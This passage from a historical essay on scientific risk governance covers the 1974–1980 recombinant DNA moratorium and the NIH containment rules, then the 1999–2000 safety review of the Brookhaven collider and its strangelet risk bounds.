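The committee's answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), became known as the Berg letter. It asked scientists everywhere to join a moratorium, an agreed halt to specified work until someone has examined its risks. The halt covered two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry;
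- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass on) or to other DNA that copies itself.

The letter also urged caution with animal DNA in general, because it often contains sequences that resemble those of tumour viruses. Its eleven signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might delay or even end some worthwhile research.

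Nobody could enforce the request for a halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says scientists everywhere observed it and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The field was small, and the people asking for the halt had a lot to lose from it. The signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together.

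The conference the letter had called for met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the work to go ahead, and he heckled, saying nobody could even measure the risks. Another participant said he had swallowed his own engineered bacteria and felt fine, but a single healthy volunteer can rule out only a risk of illness above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

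The lawyers were more persuasive. In *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), from the American broadcaster NPR, Alex Capron, who was there, recalled them warning that if the scientists were not careful, people who knew and cared less about the research would step in. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, who had earlier warned NASA about microbes from space, voted against the final document, but most of the others supported it.

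### Matching the barrier to a guess

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made it their main rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the estimates would at first be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted precautions to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk.

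NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, after its advisers had argued over three drafts. Most of the people who wrote in about an early draft thought it too lax. The final guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Estimated risk | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | An ordinary laboratory with open benches and good hygiene |
| P2 | Low | Restricted access during the work; safety cabinets for steps that create a lot of airborne droplets |
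| P3 | Moderate | A separate area behind double doors, with air flowing inwards; all work with open vessels in safety cabinets |
| P4 | High | A sealed, isolated building or suite with airlocks and showers; gas-tight cabinets with built-in gloves; treatment of all air and waste |

A second scale ranked the bacterium itself. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with a plasmid that could not transfer itself to other bacteria. EK2 meant a version that scientists had weakened so that no more than one in 100 million cells could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and in people or other primates. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

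Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had both a P level and an EK level, so that if one barrier failed the other might still hold. NIH banned some experiments altogether:

- using DNA from dangerous germs, such as the viruses that cause smallpox and Lassa fever;
- deliberately transferring genes for very powerful toxins, including snake venoms;
- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species;
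- spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, if this could make a useful drug fail;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

NIH also banned growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless its advisers approved an exception. Singer explains that a P4 laboratory and a crippled bacterium could probably have contained even the banned organisms. NIH banned them anyway because the damage would be so great if both barriers failed, though nobody knew how likely that was.

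### One experiment through the scheme

In 1977, the easiest way for a biologist to find the chicken gene for egg white protein was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the chicken's DNA, putting the fragments into millions of bacteria, and searching for the one carrying the right gene. Some of the other bacteria would carry genes that nobody had examined, possibly including those of a hidden virus. For shotgun experiments with bird DNA, the guidelines required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment.

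If the biologist first purified the gene until it made up 99% of the sample, and showed that the sample contained no harmful genes, either barrier could be lowered by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once a single strain carrying the gene had passed thorough tests, the work could move to P2 with EK1. Biologists could therefore work under less strict containment once they knew more about what was in the bacteria.

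A shotgun experiment with human DNA required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Since no EK3 bacterium existed, P4 with EK2 was the only option. The guidelines treated DNA as more dangerous the more closely its source was related to humans, because a virus hidden in an ape's DNA seemed more likely to infect people than one hidden in a frog's. This is plausible, but nobody had measured how much the risk rose from frog to bird to ape, or whether the lowest risk was above zero.

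The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original rules bound only research supported by NIH. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to work they funded, but compliance was voluntary for companies spending their own money. Even NIH's own grant-holders did not always comply. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

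### A bacterium that should die outside the laboratory

The first approved EK2 bacterium was chi-1776, which Roy Curtiss built at the University of Alabama and named for the bicentennial of American independence. Curtiss disabled the genes it needed to make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so laboratory workers had to supply the chemical in its food. If the bacterium escaped and grew without the chemical, its wall would weaken and it would burst. Chi-1776 also could not make one component of DNA, and bile in the gut would kill it. It was so delicate that many researchers found it hard to grow even in the laboratory.

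The one-in-100-million standard was strict, but it did not guarantee that nothing would survive. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so if someone spilled all of it, a strain that only just met the standard could leave

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000 survivors.

Most accidents would release far fewer cells. The guidelines were written for spills of a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria, and even one survivor would be unlikely in a spill that small.

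When Stuart Levy of Tufts University gave disabled strains to volunteers, more of the bacteria survived in the gut than scientists had predicted. Laboratory tests had overestimated the barrier, so the EK3 tests in people would have been useful. Levy's result doesn't mean that the bacteria could settle in the gut or spread.

### NIH's one in a trillion

NIH tried to put a number on the danger in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). For one hypothetical low-risk experiment, it supposed that a bacterium had a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving outside, and a one-in-a-million chance of then finding somewhere to multiply. The combined probability is

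0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion. NIH had no data on the remaining steps, in which the organism must reach a victim, carry a harmful gene, use that gene, and make enough of the product to do damage. It set each of these probabilities at 1, the most pessimistic value possible.

The one-in-a-trillion figure is for a single bacterium, so a litre of culture containing a trillion bacteria would give an expected one harmful escape. NIH acknowledged that people must compare the probability with the number of organisms grown, but it did not multiply the two. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if the steps that NIH could not estimate are also very unlikely, and it was more useful as a list of things to measure.

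The most important question was whether an escaped bacterium would thrive. NIH expected extra genes to be a burden, since a cell uses energy to copy DNA it does not need. It calculated that a strain making up 90% of a population, but growing 10% more slowly than its rivals, would fall to one in a million in about 200 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. A gene that helps the bacterium, such as one for antibiotic resistance in a patient taking antibiotics, would instead give it an advantage. Experiments of that kind were among the first that the Berg letter had asked scientists to stop.

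Some evidence from known germs was also encouraging. A review of 36 laboratory outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections, found none among people unconnected to the laboratory or its building. Most of those laboratories had made no serious effort to control their air or waste. But applying this evidence to recombinant organisms assumes that they would be no more contagious than the germs in the review, which was disputed.

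### Could laboratory *E. coli* cause an epidemic?

In June 1977 about fifty specialists, many of them experts on gut infections, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine whether adding DNA to the E. coli strain K-12 in the laboratory could turn it into a germ that causes epidemics. Most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar had known little about how bacteria cause disease. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, who chaired the workshop, wrote to NIH afterwards that the participants agreed unanimously that K-12 could not be changed in this way.

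They had two main reasons. First, K-12 had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in people during its fifty years in laboratories. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their stools within days. Second, a bacterium needs many abilities at once to cause an epidemic. It must survive the stomach, attach itself to the gut, withstand the body's defences, do harm and reach another person. Researchers had deliberately given K-12 known disease genes, including genes that help other strains cling to the gut or produce toxins, and had failed to make a fully dangerous germ. A random piece of chicken DNA was much less likely to produce one by accident.

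This was better evidence than anything available at Asilomar, but it answered a narrower question than Pollack's. A bacterium can harm the person who swallows it without causing an epidemic, and K-12 does not have to survive for long if it can first pass its new genes to a tougher strain in the gut. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that several participants still had doubts on both points, and that public accounts of the workshop largely left these doubts out. When the full proceedings came out almost a year later, both sides of the argument had been citing Gorbach's letter for months.

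### Tumour virus DNA in mice

The Berg letter had also asked NIH to test the hazards by experiment. An NIH team including Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin did so with polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. They chose it because it does not appear to infect people, and because very small amounts infect mice, which then produce antibodies that a blood test can detect. Theirs was one of the experiments the moratorium had stopped, and the guidelines now required them to do it in a P4 laboratory.

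The team joined the complete DNA of the virus to a plasmid and put it into chi-1776. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They reported in *Science* in March 1979 that none of the mice became infected.

This negative result could have meant that the viral DNA had been damaged during the work. To check, the team cut the DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it into mice without the bacteria, and it infected them. The DNA still worked, but the bacteria were not delivering it to mouse cells in a usable form.

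For comparison, the researchers also measured how infectious the virus's DNA was without a bacterium. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting animals. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram infected half the mice. Mice that ate microgram quantities did not become infected, although one microgram is 1,000 to 10,000 times that injected dose. The gut therefore seems to block this DNA well, whether or not it arrives inside a bacterium.

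However, the team did infect mice by injecting them with a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, though much less readily than with polyoma itself. A single copy in a plasmid is interrupted where it joins the plasmid's DNA, but two copies in a row contain a complete, unbroken set of the virus's genes, which a mouse cell can cut out and use. In *Nature* that December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that the experiments had therefore shown a new way for a tumour virus to reach an animal.

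They were right that the risk was not zero. But the risk of handling recombinant polyoma DNA has to be compared with that of handling ordinary polyoma, which biologists had long done under much lighter precautions. Putting the virus's DNA in a bacterium made it safer than the virus itself. The experiments could not settle whether a bacterium that made a toxin or a hormone would be dangerous, because such a bacterium could do harm without its DNA entering an animal's cells.

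### Relaxing the rules

NIH began to loosen the guidelines before the mouse results were published. It announced a revision in December 1978, and from January 1979 experiments with K-12 needed much less containment. A note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the change to a growing realisation that putting foreign DNA into this strain did not create the hazards scientists had feared. In September 1979 the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines, and NIH adopted a version of the exemption in January 1980.

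At least one microbiologist on the committee thought this was too fast. He pointed out that disabled strains had survived better than expected in people, as had K-12 in sewage works and on laboratory benches. Researchers had also not tested whether K-12 could pass genes to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. He also complained that biologists were running a letter-writing campaign for exemptions. His scientific objections were about real gaps in the research, but none was evidence that a foreign gene would make the bacteria harmful.

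By October 1977, Berg no longer thought the evidence supported his original fear, and he opposed a bill in Congress that would have regulated the research. Opposing the bill gave him and many of his colleagues a reason to play down the danger, but he still held the same view long after the bill had failed. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that, in the overwhelming judgement of their field, the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. By then most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were unregulated, and good high schools included them in their lessons.

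### Weighing the outcome

Berg and Singer count "literally millions" of experiments in the first twenty years without any documented harm to public health. By the rule of three, a million harmless experiments exclude a risk above three in a million per experiment. That is a strong result for ordinary accidents but a weak one for a catastrophe that might happen only once. Few of the experiments were of the kinds NIH had banned, and a gradual rise in cancer would be hard to trace to a laboratory.

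The stronger evidence is about mechanisms. Besides the findings on K-12, biologists learned that genes move between species in nature far more often than they had realised in 1975. A gene crossing between species was therefore not the unprecedented event people had imagined. This comparison with nature is most convincing for random fragments of DNA, and much less so for combinations designed to be harmful, which may never have arisen in nature.

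NIH estimated that a safety cabinet for a P3 laboratory cost about $5,000 and would serve three people, while new air handling might cost $200 per square foot. A P4 suite with two small rooms, 400 square feet in all, would cost about $750,000, or nearly $1,900 per square foot. Fewer than 30 American facilities could potentially meet the P4 standard, so most universities could not do shotgun experiments with human DNA.

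Delay was probably the larger burden. The moratorium lasted about seven months, but some work then had to wait for suitable buildings and approved bacteria. A trade article filed with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes a company that wanted to work with mammalian DNA and with the microbes that produce most antibiotics, but could not under the rules. In 1978 a Harvard team took its human insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech, a new company in San Francisco, avoided the tighter restrictions by assembling the human insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently than DNA from human cells.

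Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982. Without the rules it might have arrived a year or two sooner, but nobody can be sure. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than expected mainly because the biology was harder than anyone had thought.

Some of the spending would have been worthwhile even if everyone had known that recombinant DNA was harmless. In the 1960s molecular biologists had handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a plug of cotton for protection. Many had come from physics or chemistry and had little training with germs. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church count better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results. The moratorium only stopped work, so it had no such benefit.

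The decision to halt the experiments looks reasonable given what people knew in 1974. A delay of a few months was minor compared with the possible harm, and the scientists used the time to design barriers. The P4 requirement for human DNA is harder to defend after Falmouth, because the evidence against an epidemic was already good and the rule blocked medically important work. NIH took about eighteen months to respond to the workshop, a long time for a researcher waiting for a laboratory but much faster than most safety rules change.

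### What Asilomar left out

The organisers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. Wright argues that this turned a political question about how to use a powerful technology into a technical question about laboratory accidents, which scientists could then claim only they were qualified to answer. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biology at Arizona State University, similarly argues that the scientists took it upon themselves to decide which risks were real, and treated the public's other concerns as reactions to be managed. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on biotechnology, adds that self-regulation may win public acceptance for a while but has led to distrust in the long run.

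Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate. The conference had only a few days, they write, and uses such as altering human genes were too speculative in 1975 to discuss sensibly, while experiments that might endanger public health were about to begin. They also argue that guidelines were better than a law because NIH could relax them as evidence came in.

This is a good defence of the order in which the scientists took up the questions, but a weaker defence of who answered them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions. The residents reached almost the same conclusion as the experts,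 so including the public earlier would probably have changed the rules very little, and it need not have led to the bans that scientists feared.

The exclusion of weapons rested partly on the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, only a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). That July, the American government confirmed that the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Discussing weapons at the conference would hardly have stopped them, but it might have made other scientists less willing to assume that the treaty had dealt with the problem.

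Money was a more awkward omission. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on the gene-joining method. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The application would at least have been relevant to people deciding how far to trust them.

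### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. The organisers invited social scientists, campaigners, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers, partly because critics had called the first conference too narrow. The virologist Michael Imperiale told NPR that leaving the decision to experts had been appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but that researchers should no longer decide alone. The tools are now cheap and widely available, so a moratorium among a few leading laboratories would stop much less.

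The wider range of participants made agreement harder. In 1975 the scientists considered one set of experiments and could finish with a vote. In 2025 they discussed weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, mirror bacteria (microbes built from mirror-image molecules) and public control of biotechnology. They produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. According to Cobb, even with an open agenda they did not debate some of the most divisive subjects, such as editing human embryos or using engineered genes to wipe out pests, and hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had raised that last subject themselves.

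They spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this, and was told it did not. Measuring these risks is more pressing than it was in 1975 because some researchers now want to release their organisms on purpose. One proposal is to put bacteria in concrete to repair its cracks. These bacteria would have to survive outside to be useful, so researchers couldn't rely on a sealed laboratory or use a bacterium like chi-1776.

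## The safety review of the Brookhaven collider, 1999–2000

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island could not contain the hazard the way biologists could, by weakening their bacteria and working with them in sealed rooms. The particle that people feared could have grown heavy enough to sink through any floor. The physicists could only delay their experiment, cancel it, or show that it was safe.

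The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) sent two beams of atomic nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring and collided them at nearly the speed of light. In gold beams, each proton or neutron carried 100 billion electronvolts (100 GeV). Physicists hoped the collisions would melt the nuclei into a quark-gluon plasma, which consists of the particles normally bound inside protons and neutrons. This plasma last existed about a microsecond after the Big Bang.

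### A letter, a newspaper story and four physicists

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, asking whether RHIC could make a miniature black hole. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that it was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that collisions might make strangelets, small lumps of a new kind of matter, though he thought a disaster implausible. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, doubts that the reply reassured anyone.

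On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The next day the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced that there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. He had also asked four physicists, Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to set out the safety arguments in a single report, but they had not yet reached their conclusion when he made the announcement. The laboratory already had permission to operate the ring and had begun testing it on 24 June, as its staff bulletin reported (Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999)).

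Physicists in California had faced a similar question twenty years earlier, with almost no public notice. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had joined two accelerators to form the Bevalac, which fired nuclei at stationary targets. Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick had suggested that strongly compressed nuclear matter might settle into a denser form, perhaps more stable than ordinary nuclei. At a conference in 1974, someone asked what would happen if this denser matter could also grow.

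Seven physicists, including Lee, met in January 1978 to consider this. After a day and a half they agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make such matter and needed no special precautions. To grow, the matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, since a positive charge would repel other nuclei. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without harming it. The Bevalac had accelerated light nuclei since the mid-1970s but did not accelerate uranium until 1981–82, so the review came before the more worrying experiments. The physicists' whole case fills one page, dated May 1979. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could find no record of it.

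### Black holes and an unstable vacuum

The Brookhaven reviewers quickly dismissed the risk of black holes. To form one, two colliding gold nuclei would have to squeeze all their energy into a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometres, whereas a gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometres. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) measured how close a collision would come to this using a ratio that reaches 1 when a black hole forms. They calculated the ratio as 10⁻²², but the mass and size they used give about 3 × 10⁻³³. Their error overstated the danger by a factor of tens of billions, so it did not affect their conclusion.

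Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower-energy one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 how often high-energy collisions occur naturally. By their formula, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have collided with one another at RHIC's energy or above about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe that could have affected Earth. Gold is much rarer, but the same formula gives roughly 10³⁵ gold collisions, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would produce in ten years. The lack of any recorded decay is limited evidence of safety, however, because nobody would have survived one to record it.

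### What a dangerous strangelet would need

Most of the review dealt with strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of strange matter. Protons and neutrons contain two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. If some turned into strange quarks, they could drop into empty low-energy states. But creating the heavier quarks takes energy, and nobody could calculate reliably which effect was larger. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei could still exist, because many quarks in a nucleus would have to turn strange at the same moment for it to become strange matter.

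A disaster would require four things to be true:

- Strange matter would have to be stable without outside pressure. Physicists and astronomers had searched for it and found none.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to come to rest in surrounding material. Surface effects make small lumps less stable, as they do with light nuclei.
- A collision would have to make such a lump. The debris would be about ten times too hot for something so loosely bound to condense from it.
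- The strangelet would have to carry a negative charge. Strange quarks are negative, but their extra weight should make them slightly scarce, leaving the lump positive.

A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and sit in ordinary material like an odd atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make it positive. It could then absorb electrons until it was negative again and attract another nucleus. Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop it growing. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

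The reviewers could estimate how often a collision might make a strangelet, if strangelets exist. They considered one as heavy as about 20 protons and containing 16 strange quarks. One model, fitted to results from an older and less powerful Brookhaven accelerator, gave one such strangelet in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions. Another gave one in 10⁴³. Even at the higher rate, ten years of RHIC would yield on average

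2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 10²⁷) = 10⁻¹⁶ strangelets.

Both models predict fewer strangelets at RHIC's higher energy, and a negatively charged strangelet would need even more strange quarks. The reviewers had no comparable estimate for a more speculative process, in which the plasma cools by shedding particles and leaves strange quarks behind, but they thought the hot matter would expand too quickly for this to work.

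Experiments alone could not rule out strangelets at RHIC. Armstrong, Barish and colleagues report in *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions* that they found no strangelets in about 30 billion of the most head-on collisions at the older accelerator. Their upper limit was about one strangelet per 100 million collisions. RHIC would produce some 20 billion equally head-on collisions, so the limit allowed up to about 200 strangelets.

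### The bound from the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays, and its soil contains iron. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per proton or neutron have struck iron there about 10²⁸ times. If RHIC's collisions would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, the same rate on the Moon would have made

10²⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁶

of them, and one would have been enough to destroy it.

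RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, however, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and much of the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would break up against other nuclei before it could stop. The Moon's survival is therefore evidence of RHIC's safety only if some strangelets emerge slowly, among the remains of the nucleus that was hit. Busza and colleagues thought this likely, and in the revised version of their paper they counted one lunar strangelet in a million as surviving.

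That leaves 10²² effective collisions. For the Moon to have produced fewer than one surviving strangelet on average, the chance per collision must be below 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 2 in 100 billion, for a ten-year run. The bound is much weaker if strangelets form only at RHIC's energy or only from very heavy nuclei, because such cosmic rays are rarer:

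| Collisions taken as comparable to RHIC's | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Upper bound on disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 in a million |
| Gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | None |

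The reviewers favoured the strongest bound because theory suggested that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is a fair substitute for gold. But the collisions most like those at RHIC give no bound.

Even the other bounds are a little low. Kent noted in 2015 that if the Moon should have produced one surviving strangelet on average, it still had a 37% chance of producing none. By the rule of three, each bound would have to be three times higher to reach the usual 95% confidence.

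### The bound from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues at CERN looked for natural collisions that would be evidence of safety even under the worst assumptions. They supposed that strangelets form only when two very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy or above, and only at low speed relative to the collision's center of mass. Under these assumptions, the Moon's survival does not show that RHIC is safe. But cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and a strangelet produced this way could move slowly enough to survive, drift with the surrounding gas and end up inside a new star.

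If p is the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet, their calculation gives about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets per star. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year, averaged over 10 billion years. Each star should blow up much like a supernova. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues allowed strangelets to cause half of them, or 0.0025 a year. That gives

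p < 0.0025 ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹.

The upper bound on the probability of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years is 2 in 100 million. If strangelets consume stars too slowly for the stars to look like supernovae, the bound could be a hundred times higher.

This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to stop inside the Earth but decay during the millions of years a star takes to form. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined several such gaps in the bounds. The Moon argument still works for short-lived strangelets, so both arguments fail only if strangelets are short-lived and form only at low speed relative to the collision. Busza and colleagues called this combination highly contrived, but conceded in their revision that no bound drawn purely from observation was completely satisfactory.

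### 120 expected deaths

Kent objected to how people had described these numbers. With about 6 billion people alive, the supernova bound gives

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

By the same arithmetic, the 1-in-100,000 lunar bound allows an expected 60,000 deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. He argued that, because people are normally averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone should be no more acceptable than the certainty of killing the expected number.

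The figure of 120 expected deaths comes from an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent thought the true probability was exactly zero if current theory was right. When someone offers the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, his test is to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the true risk were that high. To keep expected deaths below one, the probability has to be under about 1.6 in 10 billion. Only the most favourable lunar bound meets that limit, and in expected deaths it still allows the equivalent of about a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

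For a stricter standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste. They required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill about five people. Killing 6 billion people is roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower:

10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The supernova bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher than Kent's first limit. Kent lowered that limit to about 10⁻²² a year when he counted the people who might live while the Earth remains habitable.

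Multiplying the bound by the world's population is the usual way to compare risks, though Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd". A better objection is that the standard for nuclear waste is an unusually strict benchmark and that RHIC had benefits to set against its risks. Kent accepted that benefits might justify a looser limit, but replied that they could not make the risk negligible, as the public had been told it was.

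Others suggested tolerating any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is about one in a billion a year. The supernova bound is twice that. Kent also saw no reason why an existing danger should justify adding another, any more than a factory owner could justify killing the neighbours by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

### The reassurances and the reply from theory

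The first version of Busza and colleagues' paper gave weaker lunar bounds of 1 in 10,000 if strangelets form only at RHIC's energy, and 2 in 100,000 if they form only from gold. They wrote that these cases still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent offered a likely explanation for this judgment. The reviewers had first supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet, and found that at least 10,000 would then have survived on the Moon. The Moon's survival decisively rules that out. But if RHIC had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, the Moon would have produced just one on average, and the Moon could easily have escaped.

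After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases, recalculated the bounds and stated that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again or to publicise the change, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. The physics conclusion had not changed, but the reviewers no longer made the claim the public had heard, that observations alone were enough to establish safety.

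They replied that theory alone excludes the danger. They accepted that calculations about quarks are often imprecise, and trusted them only where the margin was many powers of ten. A disaster would also require several separate theoretical arguments to fail together. This is a strong case, and Kent did not try to refute it. But he warned against treating theory and observation as independent safeguards, because the observational bounds also depend on theory, and an error about how strangelets behave could undermine both.

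The theoretical case for safety became stronger in November 2000, a few months after RHIC's collisions began, when Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus published a paper on strangelets. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, Madsen showed that medium-sized strangelets must carry a positive charge, while lighter ones are extremely unstable and heavier ones are hard to make in a collision. Kent had argued for doing this kind of research first, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments. A delay would have meant losing some time on an expensive machine, but it would not have made the danger harder to study.

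The choice of reviewers also drew criticism. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, thought all four had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed a second team to argue that the collider was dangerous. Kapusta defended the panel, noting that its members had mostly not worked together and that physicists enjoy finding faults in one another's work. That habit helped outsiders find the weakness in the Moon argument and the misleading language, but nobody had been assigned to look for such faults before the laboratory announced that RHIC was safe.

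### Twenty-five years of collisions

RHIC began colliding nuclei in the summer of 2000 and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Physicists found the quark-gluon plasma they were looking for, and it flowed like a nearly frictionless liquid rather than the gas they had expected. The public radio station WSHU (2026) reported a total of over 300 trillion collisions.

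By the rule of three, 300 trillion collisions without a disaster exclude a chance of disaster above 10⁻¹⁴ per collision. This limit is 100,000 times weaker than the supernova bound, and many of the collisions involved protons or light nuclei rather than gold. A slow disaster might also not be apparent yet. Direct searches for strangelets at RHIC give even weaker limits. In *Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*, the STAR Collaboration examined 61 million head-on gold collisions and could exclude only production rates above roughly one in a million to one in 10 million. The case for RHIC's safety still rests mainly on the theory of strangelets.

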